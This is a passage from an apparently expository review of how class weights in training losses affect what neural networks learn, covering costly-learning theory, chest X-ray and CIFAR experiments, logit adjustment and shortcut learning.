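Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, show that the same formula holds when the weights multiply any smooth, strictly proper loss for two outcomes. Solving it for q gives q = w₀p / (w₀p + w₁(1 − p)). Autor and colleagues generalise the result to many classes and to any table of non-negative payoffs in which every class has at least one answer with a positive payoff. The best report for each class is its expected payoff divided by the sum of the expected payoffs of all the classes. The class with the highest report is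 therefore the answer with the highest expected payoff, which is the purpose of the weights.

The effect on learning appears when the best report goes back into the loss. Gans works out the resulting Bayes risk and differentiates it twice. The curvature is that of ordinary log loss multiplied by

w₀w₁ / ((1 − q)w₀ + q w₁)

Take weights of 1.98 on pneumonia and 0.02 on its absence, which have a ratio of 99 to 1 and an average of 1.

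| Posterior q | Best report with weights | Curvature, squared error | Curvature, log loss | Curvature, weighted log loss | Weighted ÷ unweighted log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 2 | 1,001 | 1,805 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 2 | 101 | 101 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 2 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 2 | 11.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Over most of the range, the weights remove most of the reward for sharper posteriors. Autor and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. The large weight on pneumonia makes errors on those images count for more. But it also pushes the reported probability close to 1 whatever the model has learned, which leaves little loss on pneumonia images for further learning to remove. The loss on the other images is still large, but it has a tiny weight. Suppose two equal groups of patients have risks of 30% and 70%. A model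 that cannot tell them apart reports 0.99 for everyone, and one that can reports 0.977 and 0.996. Telling the groups apart reduces the loss by 0.082 under ordinary log loss and by 0.003 under the weighted version.

For very rare events, the weighted loss instead rewards learning more than the unweighted loss does. When the weights average 1, the two losses have equal curvature at the posterior where the weighted report is 0.5, which is 1% here. Below 1%, the weighted loss rewards learning up to nearly twice as much. Autor and colleagues note that weighting raises the marginal incentive at extreme probabilities, and that it could conceivably provide the best incentives where initial learning is very easy.

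How much value the weights remove therefore depends on which patients are in the data. In the hospital example, where the prior is 10.3%, the weights cut the value of knowing the hospital from 0.107 to 0.023, a drop of almost four-fifths. If instead 1.3% of images show pneumonia, as in CheXNet's training data, and a feature splits the patients into groups with pneumonia rates of 0.5% and 5%, the weights cut the feature's value from 0.0082 to 0.0063, a drop of about a quarter.

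### The case for weighting

Someone might reply that weights should favor the distinctions that affect decisions, which seems sensible if a model can learn only so much. Autor and colleagues call this view the aligned learning premise. For example, a doctor with a treatment threshold of 1% needs fine distinctions around 1% but has no use for the difference between 30% and 70%, since both patients get treated. The weighted loss keeps the full reward for learning at 1% and removes most of it at 50%.

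When a model's capacity is constrained, training on the weighted loss finds the lowest weighted loss in the feasible set. Training without weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards cannot achieve a lower one.

A weighted loss can lead a model to learn less overall, because it reduces the reward for learning many distinctions without making them easier to learn. The model can then have a higher weighted loss than one that trained without weights and learned more. Autor and colleagues found this pattern with X-rays and photographs. It would not occur if training always found the best option in a fixed feasible set.

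### Contraction and separation

Gans turns the argument about costly learning into two theorems. In his model, training chooses a distribution of posteriors Q that minimises

E[H(Q)] + C(Q)

where C is the learning cost. The cost can take almost any form, including the mutual information of rational inattention, but more spread-out posteriors must never cost less. If learning were free, training would reveal everything under either loss and the weights would affect only the reports.

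The contraction theorem needs two further conditions. Adding the user's preferences to the loss must not make the Bayes risk more curved at any posterior. The posteriors from the two kinds of training must also be comparable, meaning that one set is a more spread-out version of the other with the same average. For example, posteriors of 10% and 50% are a more spread-out version of 25% and 35% if each posterior applies to half the cases.

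The proof uses the same kind of swap as the tests that Caplin and Dean derived for human learners. Call the posteriors from ordinary training Q₀ and those from weighted training Q₁. Since Q₀ is the best choice for the ordinary loss, replacing it with Q₁ cannot lower that loss plus the learning cost. Replacing Q₁ with Q₀ cannot lower the weighted loss plus the cost either. When these two inequalities are added together, the learning costs cancel, which leaves

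E[D(Q₁)] ≤ E[D(Q₀)], where D(q) = H_weighted(q) − H_ordinary(q)

D is convex because the weighted Bayes risk is less curved, so the average of D rises as the posteriors spread out. Q₁ therefore cannot be more spread out than Q₀. If the two are comparable, Q₁ must be a contraction of Q₀, with its posteriors pulled in towards the prior.

The separation theorem follows from this. For each action a user could take, the expected harm is a straight line in q. A user who always takes the best action gets the lowest of these lines at each q, and the minimum of straight lines is concave. Spreading out the posteriors therefore never increases a user's expected harm. Under these conditions, ordinary training followed by ex post adjustment is at least as good as weighted training for every user, however they weigh the harms of different errors. This is stronger than a result for one chosen weighting,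 and it matters when several hospitals use the same model or when a hospital later changes its policy.

Invented figures for a two-group case that Gans describes show how a contraction can make a model useless to its user. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease, and ordinary training produces two equal groups with posteriors of 10% and 50%. A false positive does 2 units of harm and a false negative does 3, so the user flags patients at or above a threshold of 2/5, or 40%. The user leaves the low-risk group alone, with an expected harm of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and flags the high-risk group, with an expected harm of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The average is 0.65. If the posteriors contract to 25% and 35%, nobody reaches the threshold, and the average harm rises to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, the same as with no model. Lowering the threshold to 30% would separate the groups again, but flagging patients at 35% would do more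 harm than leaving them alone.

A contraction this large requires a big change in the loss. Gans solves one example exactly, with a quadratic Bayes risk and a cost that grows with the square of the posteriors' variance. In that example, the variance is proportional to the curvature until learning is complete. Moving the posteriors from 10% and 50% to 25% and 35% cuts their variance to a sixteenth, so the curvature would have to fall by the same factor. Weights in proportion to these error costs, 1.2 and 0.8, keep the curvature of log loss between 0.8 and 1.2 times its original value, and slightly increase it at a posterior of 30%. Weights of 1.98 and 0.02 reduce it to about a fifteenth at that posterior. The theory therefore gives little reason for concern about mild weights, but much more reason for concern about the extreme ones that engineers use for rare diseases.

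### The scale of the loss

Whether weighting makes the Bayes risk less curved depends on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. For class-weighted log loss, Gans shows that weighting lowers the curvature at every posterior, relative to ordinary log loss, only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 lower it everywhere. Weights of 1.98 and 0.02 raise it for posteriors below 1%. Weights of 99 and 1 never lower it, and they almost double it at even odds. All three pairs have the same ratio and lead to the same optimal reports, but with a fixed learning cost the last pair would encourage more learning than ordinary log loss does.

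Autor and colleagues doubt that multiplying a loss by a constant would increase a network's reward for learning, because they argue that in practice engineers would reduce the step size to compensate. In their own experiments, they scaled the loss weights so that a model that reports only the base rates has the same expected loss with and without weighting. Economists who design payments face a similar problem. Liu and Saona explain that without a limit on payments, an employer could make the incentive to learn as large as they liked by paying more, so comparing payment rules makes sense only within a limit.

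Multiplying both weights by the same number does not change how points on one curve compare. With 99-to-1 weights, the ratio of weighted to unweighted curvature is always 99 times as high for posteriors near 0 as for posteriors near 1. This weighting therefore always shifts the reward for learning towards patients at low risk. Whether it reduces the total reward depends on the scale of the weights and on the patients.

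In their usual forms, log loss is more curved than squared error at every posterior, so Gans's theory predicts that log loss produces more informative models for any given learning cost. But if an engineer multiplies squared error by 10, its curvature becomes 20. Log loss is then more curved only at posteriors below about 5% or above about 95%, so the theory no longer ranks the two.

### When posteriors are not comparable

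Two models can each separate patients to whom the other gives the same score. A model trained with heavy weights might separate risks of 0.1% from risks of 1% but give the same score to patients at 40% and 70%, while an unweighted model does the reverse. Neither set of posteriors is then a contraction of the other. A doctor with a threshold of 0.5% may prefer the weighted model, and one with a threshold of 50% may prefer the unweighted model. This can realistically happen with rare diseases, because the weights can increase the curvature for some patients and reduce it for others.

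Gans argues that comparability is a natural assumption when a single setting, such as training time or model size, controls how much a model learns. Without that assumption, the conclusion is weaker. If weighting lowers the curvature everywhere, the weighted model can't be strictly more informative than the unweighted one.

Researchers can test for a contraction directly. They first convert the weighted and unweighted models' scores into calibrated probabilities with the same average. For each cutoff k, they then calculate the average amount by which each model's predictions exceed k, counting the excess as zero for predictions below k. If weighting has caused a contraction, this average excess is at least as high for the unweighted model at every cutoff. Gans concedes that contraction is the wrong description if the two models' curves of average excess against k cross repeatedly from one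 experiment to the next.

Comparability is a much stronger assumption when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a model has to distinguish between pneumonia, a collapsed lung and healthy lungs. One version might separate healthy patients from sick ones without distinguishing the two diseases, while another might identify collapsed lungs but confuse pneumonia with healthy lungs. Neither version is more informative in general. Gans extends both theorems to many outcomes by assuming that the posteriors are still comparable, but considers this implausible for a language model that generates whole texts.

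Users may also have information of their own. A doctor who knows a patient's temperature needs a model whose predictions add information beyond the temperature, and a model with more spread-out predictions overall could add less among patients with a fever. The separation theorem would cover this doctor only if the contraction held separately at each temperature.

### When probabilities are hard to use

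The separation theorem assumes that users can turn a probability into the best decision without effort. Gans cites an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists probabilities from an AI system and told them the probabilities were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments.

To allow for this, Gans applies rational inattention a second time, now to the user. Reading a model's output costs a price per nat of information about the outcome, and the user either pays for all of it or ignores the model. Weighted training can then be better than ordinary training, because its less informative output takes less effort to use. If users would consult either model, the weighted one is better when

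price × information saved > decision value lost

For the user with a threshold of 40%, a detailed model might sort patients into four equal groups, at 1%, 19%, 41% and 59%, while a simpler model merges these groups in pairs, at 10% and 50%. Both models lead to the same decisions and reduce the expected loss from errors by 0.25, from 0.9 to 0.65. But the detailed model conveys 0.137 nats and the simpler one 0.102. If reading each nat adds a loss of 2, reading the detailed output adds 0.27, which is more than the 0.25 it saves, so the user ignores it. Reading the simpler output adds only 0.20, so the user reads it and makes better decisions.

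The simple model does better here because it merges only patients who get the same treatment. The contraction theorem doesn't guarantee that class weights would merge the right patients. Contracting the output to 25% and 35% also makes it easier to read, but removes all the information the user needed.

The reversal also depends on the user not being able to simplify the output. Gans points out that a designer can often avoid the trade-off by training without weights and then showing users risk bands or a plain recommendation. In this example, a screen that shows only whether a patient's risk is above 40% would reduce the detailed model's output to the simple model's without changing the training.

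## Experiments that changed only the weights in the loss

No one can observe a network's learning cost directly, so researchers have to test the theory indirectly. They can train the same network on the same images with different loss weights and check whether it learns different things. Two teams of economists have done this with chest X-rays. Caplin, Martin and Marx belong to both teams, and both teams used the same public image collection, so the two sets of results are not independent.

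### Separating what a network learned from what it reported

In the larger experiment, Caplin and colleagues trained CheXNeXt, a successor to CheXNet, to detect pneumonia in 112,120 X-rays. They used log loss and varied only the weights, which were 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 on pneumonia images and, correspondingly, 0.3, 0.1 or 0.01 on all others. For each pair of weights they trained several hundred networks (the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and 480 in another). They then averaged the scores for each image from 96 networks that had not been trained on it, which removes most of the effect of chance in a single training run.

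The raw scores can't be compared across weights, because the weights change what a network outputs as well as what it learns. For a patient with a 1.3% risk, the score that minimizes the expected loss is about 0.03 at a weight of 0.7, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.57 at 0.99. The team therefore first checked that the scores were loss-calibrated, meaning that replacing every instance of one score with another would not lower the loss used in training. They sorted the images into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with its actual rate of pneumonia. At all three weights, and with no weighting, the groups' results lay close to the curve that the loss implies.

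The learner in this experiment is an ensemble of 96 networks, and a single network might not have passed this check. Deep networks are often overconfident, and Caplin and colleagues note that averaging several networks reduces this.

Since each score corresponds to exactly one posterior, the team could undo the effect of the weights and recover what each committee had learned. They could then work out how well that knowledge would serve any of the three losses, if someone converted it into the best possible scores for that loss. They call the resulting grid the value-of-learning matrix. It shows the average loss, multiplied here by 100:

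| Loss used for scoring | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| Weight 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| Weight 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The networks trained at 0.7 have the lowest loss in all three rows, including the two where the loss puts far more weight on pneumonia than their own training did. If training picks the best option from a fixed feasible set, as capacity-constrained learning assumes, then training at 0.99 should have done at least as well on its own loss as training at 0.7, since whatever the networks trained at 0.7 learned was evidently feasible. Every row should therefore have its smallest number in the column with the matching weight, but only the top row does.

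The team rejected capacity-constrained learning with p = 0.001, after resampling the images 10,000 times and correcting for multiple comparisons. The resampling varied the images but not the trained networks, so the p-value doesn't account for random variation between training runs. That omission should be small because each score is based on 96 networks.

Switching to the networks trained at 0.7 would lower the 0.9 loss by only about 0.08% and the 0.99 loss by about 0.4%. These percentages understate the difference, because none of the networks could remove most of the loss. A model that used only the overall pneumonia rate of 1.27% would have a loss of about 0.0154 under the 0.99 weights. The networks trained at that weight reduced it by about 0.0017, to 0.0137, and the networks trained at 0.7 would reduce it by another 0.00005. That further reduction is about 3% of the first, which is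 small but not negligible.

### Testing for a learning cost

Costly learning allows a learner to pass up better information because acquiring it takes too much effort. That could explain the table, but it could explain almost anything unless something restricts what that effort can be. Caplin and Dean's swap test, which economists call "no improving attention cycles", provides the restriction. A learner fails the test if swapping what it learned under two losses would lower their total, for example by lowering one loss by 1 and raising the other by only 0.5. With three losses, the test also covers rotating what the learner learned among all three.

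In units of 0.00001, exchanging the 0.7 and 0.9 networks lowers the 0.9 loss by 2.529 and raises the 0.7 loss by 2.548. The total rises by 0.019, so the networks pass the test. The margins are larger for the 0.99 networks. Exchanging them with the 0.9 networks raises the total by about 5.5, and with the 0.7 networks by about 7. The team could not reject costly learning at any level of significance.

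This support is much weaker than it sounds. The 0.7 and 0.9 networks pass by less than 1% of either number in the comparison, and when the team resampled the images, only 53% of the samples met the condition exactly. That is roughly what we would expect if chance decided the comparison between 0.7 and 0.9. The remaining evidence, from the 0.99 networks, is clearer. The information they lacked would have lowered their own loss less than the other losses.

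The test used by Caplin and colleagues in effect checks whether the actual matching of the three committees to the three losses has the lowest total loss of the six possible matchings. Ties aside, only one matching can pass, so a learner whose knowledge had nothing to do with its loss would pass one time in six. Caplin and colleagues defend the test's power by noting that any other matching would have failed, but this follows automatically from the actual matching having passed.

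If costly learning does hold, the same numbers put bounds on the costs of learning, which an earlier version of the paper calculates. The implied cost fell as the weight on pneumonia rose. Networks trained with a weight of 0.7 behaved as if their learning had cost between 2.529 and 2.548 units more than that of networks trained at 0.9, and between about 7.0 and 12.5 units more than that of networks trained at 0.99.

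The same version suggests where such a cost might come from. The training code cut the step size tenfold whenever the loss on held-out images stopped improving, and used that loss to decide when to stop. The loss therefore controlled how long and how finely each network trained. If this explanation is right, the pseudo-cost is partly a by-product of the stopping rule, and a different rule would change it. The same version proposes comparing the inferred costs with running time, energy use and the number of passes through the data, which would be a good way to test the explanation.

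### The same test with unknown payoffs

Economists have run this kind of test on people in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) summarises experiments by Dean and Neligh in which participants' choices were broadly consistent with costly learning. This result does not depend on any assumption about the form of the cost. Networks are better subjects in one respect, because the experimenter knows the loss exactly.

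Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, trained 200 networks of five well-known designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each test compared 20 networks of one design, trained with the same loss but for different lengths of time, from 10 to 200 passes through the data. The researchers treated the payoffs as unknown and searched for any set of payoffs, one for each network, that would make the 20 networks look like rational learners with a common learning cost.

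All five designs passed, but a pass means little with so much freedom. Payoffs of zero for every answer satisfy the conditions trivially, so the researchers measured how far each group was from failing. When they required all 20 networks to share the same payoffs, the networks still passed, but with an average margin about a twentieth as large. The model also oddly treats the networks' different training times as differences in payoffs, though they are naturally differences in the cost of learning.

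The payoffs from the shared version do not measure the training objective. For the VGG16 design, the simplest payoffs consistent with the data made a correct answer on a truck worth about 119 times as much as one on a ship. When training halved the step size every 30 passes instead of every 20, a correct answer on a ship became worth about 12 times as much as one on a truck. The ten classes are equally common in CIFAR-10, and a slightly slower schedule gives no reason to value ships over trucks.

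Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy had more success with prediction. They fitted their model to networks trained on images with various amounts of added noise, then used it to predict accuracy at noise levels in between. The predictions were within 5.9 percentage points of the actual accuracy for every class. That makes the model a useful summary of how accuracy changes with noise, but finding out whether changing an objective changes what a network learns requires an experiment that changes the objective.

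### Ninety-nine to one

Autor and colleagues made a larger change to the loss and measured single networks. They kept the 91,324 X-rays that carry just one label and trained networks to choose among all the labels, including "no finding". In each version, they gave one class 99 times the weight of each other class. They did the same with photographs, fine-tuning a vision transformer (a newer type of network, here with 86 million parameters) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. For the photographs, they gave the extra weight to the class that was hardest for the model, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

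They compared training on the weighted loss with ex post adjustment, which means training on ordinary log loss and then converting the resulting probabilities into the best scores for the weighted loss. Each figure below is an average of five runs. "Utility" is the weighted credit for correct classifications. Higher utility and lower loss are better.

| Class with extra weight | Share of training images | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post |
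|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (cloudy lung tissue) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

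Training on the weighted loss gave a higher weighted loss than ex post adjustment in every row. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower loss than the best of the five weighted runs. Ex post adjustment also gave the lower loss, 0.696 compared with 0.723, under weights that make every X-ray finding count equally in total, a common remedy for rare classes.

The benefit to people who use the classifications is less certain. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia and about 1% for maple trees, but hardly at all for cats, and it did not change on average for cardiomegaly or infiltration. A smaller gain is expected, because a better probability helps a user only when it changes the classification. The pneumonia result also depends on only about 55 cases (0.3% of roughly 18,000 test images), each with 99 times the normal weight. The paper reports the range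 across training runs but no margin of error for the choice of test images.

The gaps here are much larger than in the earlier experiment. Autor and colleagues suggest that the damage grows with the complexity of the task, since the networks now had many classes to tell apart. That may be right, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Pneumonia was about four times rarer in the second experiment, which compared weighted with unweighted training, whereas the first compared weights of 0.7 and above. The first experiment also averaged 96 networks for every score. If heavy weights mainly make each network more erratic, averaging would remove most of the harm, which would explain the smaller gaps in the first experiment.

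### Other explanations for the gap

The team's own explanation is that the weights flatten the reward for learning. Statistics offers a simpler one. Training on ordinary log loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which in large samples makes about the best possible use of the data, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. Weights make a few images count for far more than the rest and so waste some of the information in the others. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with

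effective number of examples = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the pneumonia version, about 190 of the 64,000 training images have a weight of 99 and the others have a weight of 1, so the effective number of examples is about 3,500. The formula is exact only for simple averages and gives a rough estimate for a neural network, but the drop from 64,000 would still be large even if the estimate were quite inaccurate.

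Autor and colleagues consider a version of this explanation based on the Gauss-Markov theorem, a classical result on when unweighted estimates are the most precise. They object that, if it were right, unweighted training would do better even without any adjustment, but the unweighted networks' raw probabilities scored worse on the weighted loss than the weighted networks did. The statistical argument, however, is only about how accurately a network estimates the posterior. Even an accurate estimate of 1.3% scores badly under a loss for which the best answer is 57%. The comparison therefore shows that the adjustment is necessary, but leaves open whether the weighted networks learned less because of weaker incentives or because of wasted data.

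Noisy gradients are another possible explanation. The X-ray networks trained on batches of 16 images. At a rate of 0.3%, only about one batch in 21 contains a pneumonia case, and in that batch a single image outweighs the other 15 combined by more than six to one. Most batches therefore provide almost no information about pneumonia, while a few produce large updates driven by one patient's X-ray. Autor and colleagues scaled their weights to equalise the starting loss, which controls the average size of the gradient but not how much it varies between batches.

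The differences between the four X-ray findings give some help in choosing among these explanations. By the curvature formula for two classes, 99-to-1 weights that average 1 make the reward for learning about 1.5 times the ordinary one near a base rate of 0.3%, and less than a fifth of it near 10.5%. The team's own scaling widens this difference. Weaker incentives should therefore have done most harm in the infiltration experiment and least in the pneumonia one. The results went the other way, with a gap of 7% for pneumonia and 1.4% for infiltration. Percentages of different losses are only roughly comparable, and the real task had more than two classes, but this is awkward for the incentive explanation. It suits the statistical ones better, because infiltration also has the largest effective number of examples of the four, at about 7,900. (The other three do not line up neatly.)

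The relative gap was largest for the photographs, at 27%, but noisy gradients are an unlikely cause. Each batch held 512 images, about 51 of them cats, so no single cat could dominate a step. Weaker incentives could explain the gap, and so could the drop in the effective number of examples from 50,000 to about 6,000.

None of the three studies includes a simple control that would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could assign the same mixture of weights to images at random, regardless of label. The gradients would be as noisy as under class weights and the effective number of examples as small, but each class would keep its ordinary weight on average, so the incentives would be the same as in ordinary training. If the networks still learned as badly as under class weights, incentives would explain little of the poor learning.

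The answer also affects how to interpret the first experiment. The economists' model of costly learning assumes that a piece of knowledge is equally hard to learn whatever the loss. If heavy weights make training noisier, they make learning harder as well as changing its reward, and the model would be wrong about the mechanism even where it passes its tests. The remedy also depends on the answer, because larger batches would help with noisy gradients but not with a flattened incentive.

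For every run, Autor and colleagues reported the best result over the course of training, and they picked it using the test images. This makes the figures for both methods somewhat too good, but it mostly doesn't undermine the comparison between them. It probably helps the more erratic method more, because a curve that fluctuates more has deeper dips to pick from. In the pneumonia experiment, the choice didn't affect the ranking, because the adjusted networks had the lower loss after every one of the 40 passes through the data.

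### When training goes on for longer

Class weighting is one form of importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by how much more common such examples are where the model will be used than in the training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the weights stop having any effect when training is long.

"What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?" (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) describes networks trained to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 17 different weightings from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the paper found no clear relationship between the weighting and that number. Networks with different weightings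 also mostly agreed about individual images. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed, after a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting. Among networks with the same weighting and different random starts, 78% agreed. The effect of the weighting also faded when BERT, a language model, was fine-tuned to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning.

The reason is that a large network can eventually classify every training image correctly, after which it can keep lowering the loss just by becoming more confident. For an image that the network already gets right by a margin m, log loss is approximately e^(−m). A weight of w turns this into

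w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. Even for a weight of 256, that is only about 5.5. As training pushes the margins up without limit, a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. For simple linear networks, theorists had already proved that the boundary between the classes ends up in a position that depends only on where the training examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to deep networks. Over a limited number of steps the weights can still matter, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains in its summary of their work, through their effect on the margin and through how well they match the training data to the intended use.

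Anything that stops the margins from growing should preserve the effect of the weights, and Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restores part of it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network during training, also restores part of it, though they could not say exactly why. Dropout, which does not penalise large parameters, made no difference. They found the role of regularisation perplexing, because an engineer who wants errors on one class to count ten times as much would have to tune an apparently unrelated penalty. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on toy data and CIFAR-10 and reached the same conclusions.

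This fading does not explain why weighted training did worse on the X-rays. If the weights had stopped working there, the weighted networks would have reported ordinary probabilities, and their weighted loss would have been as bad as that of the unadjusted, unweighted networks, but it was clearly better. In the larger experiment, the scores also closely followed the curves for their weights. The X-ray networks used batch normalisation and gave their best results within the first ten passes through the data (the larger experiment stopped training early), whereas the cat and dog networks ran for 1,000 passes. The two sets of experiments describe different stages of training. Weights change the answers in a short run and may reduce what the network learns, but in a very long run without regularisation they may do neither. An engineer who relied on weights to prevent missed diagnoses would then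 get a network that behaves like an unweighted one.

### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Ex post adjustment avoids both problems, because it gives the costs of errors their full effect however long training lasts. Machine-learning engineers know a close relative of it as logit adjustment. A network computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities at the last step. To apply class weights afterwards, an engineer adds the logarithm of each class's weight to its logit. For two classes,

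adjusted log-odds = ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln(w₁ / w₀)

A patient with a 1.3% risk has log-odds of −4.33. Weights of 99 to 1 add 4.60, raising the log-odds to 0.27, so a perfectly trained weighted network would report a score of 0.57 for this patient. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) credits Menon and colleagues with showing that the same kind of shift gives the best classifier when only the frequencies of the classes change, and notes that with two classes the shift is equivalent to moving the threshold.

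The adjustment requires knowing the costs or frequencies to adjust for and having accurate probabilities to start from, and training doesn't automatically provide either. A hospital that changes its policy on missed cases can add a different number, but if a disease becomes more or less common and nobody measures the change, the standard correction is no longer right. If a network has trained until nearly all its predicted risks are far too close to 0 or 1, adding 4.60 to the log-odds won't correct a confident mistake. Engineers can often fix this by recalibrating the scores on held-out data before adjusting them.

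### Evidence from other teams

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either X-ray experiment. The nearest independent evidence comes from research on cost-sensitive learning, which has compared weighted training with later adjustment for more than twenty years. Autor and colleagues cite Charles Elkan's 2001 conjecture that putting the costs into training might make little difference to performance. They also cite Vanderschueren and colleagues, who concluded from a 2022 comparison that using the costs in the final decision matters more than whether they are introduced during training or classification. Both works concern two-class models, for which Caplin and colleagues also found only small effects.

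*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compares ordinary log loss with methods that use a separate cost for each example, including weighting the loss by those costs, sampling costly examples more often and predicting the costs directly. On real data, none of these methods consistently did better than log loss, and the differences were small and went in both directions. Weighting clearly helped only on an artificial data set. Like the economists' results, these show little benefit from weighted training, but they don't reproduce the economists' finding that weighting does harm.

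These comparisons are also a limited test of what networks learn. In most of them, the researchers froze the network's representations and trained only a classifier on them, so the weights in the loss could not change which features the network computed. Training the whole network reduced the cost of errors by much more than any of the cost-sensitive methods did with frozen representations. The paper suggests that training the whole network may produce features that predict the costs, which weighting could then use. That is close to the premise that Autor and colleagues reject, that building what matters into the loss helps a network learn it. An experiment that trained whole networks with and without the weights, on several data sets and with enough runs to average out the noise, could show when each view is right.

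## Why a model that has learned an easy cue may not learn a better one

How much a feature helps a model depends on which other features the model already uses. In the two-hospital example, a network that recognises the hospital has removed about a third of its log loss before it learns anything about lungs. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the target in the training data but fails where engineers want to use the model. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of image classifiers that rely more on texture than on shape. Such a classifier might misclassify a hairless cat because the cat's wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's.

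Using a shortcut can also keep a network from learning a better feature, usually called the core feature. Part of the reason is the shape of log loss.

### How examples lose their pull

Let the margin m be the log-odds that a model gives to the correct label. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a negative margin means a wrong answer. The log loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its slope is

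pull = 1 / (1 + e^m)

which is also the probability the model gives to the wrong label. The pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 98.2%.

The gradient for a parameter adds up these pulls, each multiplied by how much the parameter would change that example's margin. Suppose a core feature could raise every image's margin equally. At the start of training, each image pulls the network towards that feature with a strength of 0.5. If an easy cue has already given every image a margin of 4, the strength is 0.018, about 28 times weaker. The pull keeps weakening as the cue raises the margins further.

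Adding a second feature would also barely lower the loss, even for an ideal learner, because at a margin of 4 the loss has already fallen from 0.693 to about 0.018.

Most shortcuts have exceptions, though. Suppose a cue matches the label on a share r of the images. A network that uses only this cue does best by giving the cue's answer a probability of r. The pull is then 1 − r on each matching image and r on each exception, so the average pull towards a core feature that is always right is

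r × (1 − r) + (1 − r) × r = 2r(1 − r)

The pull towards the better cue is 0.18 if the easy cue is right 90% of the time and about 0.02 if it is right 99% of the time. Half of this pull comes from the examples where the easy cue is wrong, however rare they are. The pull lasts as long as the network has no other way to fit those examples, but with a finite training set it can often memorise them.

### Gradient starvation

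*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features reduce the gradient for rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a theory of it. They give each feature a strength s, based on how sensitive the untrained network is to it across the data, and a response z, based on how much the trained network's output depends on it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

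dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger weakens the trained network's response to feature 2. This has been proved for log loss when feature 1 is the stronger one and the two features overlap in the same examples. The proof covers two features, two classes and networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features.

They also show the effect in a small experiment, where they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate them with a margin of just 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal position, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and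 a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit every page by following the arrows, and after that, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They add that gradient starvation can be useful, because ignoring the weak features protects the network from overfitting if the strong ones also work on new data.

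### Simplicity bias

Researchers often credit neural networks' success on new data to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the downsides of this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They define a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. Their simple feature needs one piece, while their complex features need several because the two classes alternate in five or seven bands.

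Researchers tested which features a network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples and checking whether performance fell. In one test, the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex features made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of capacity or data had not kept them from learning those features before.

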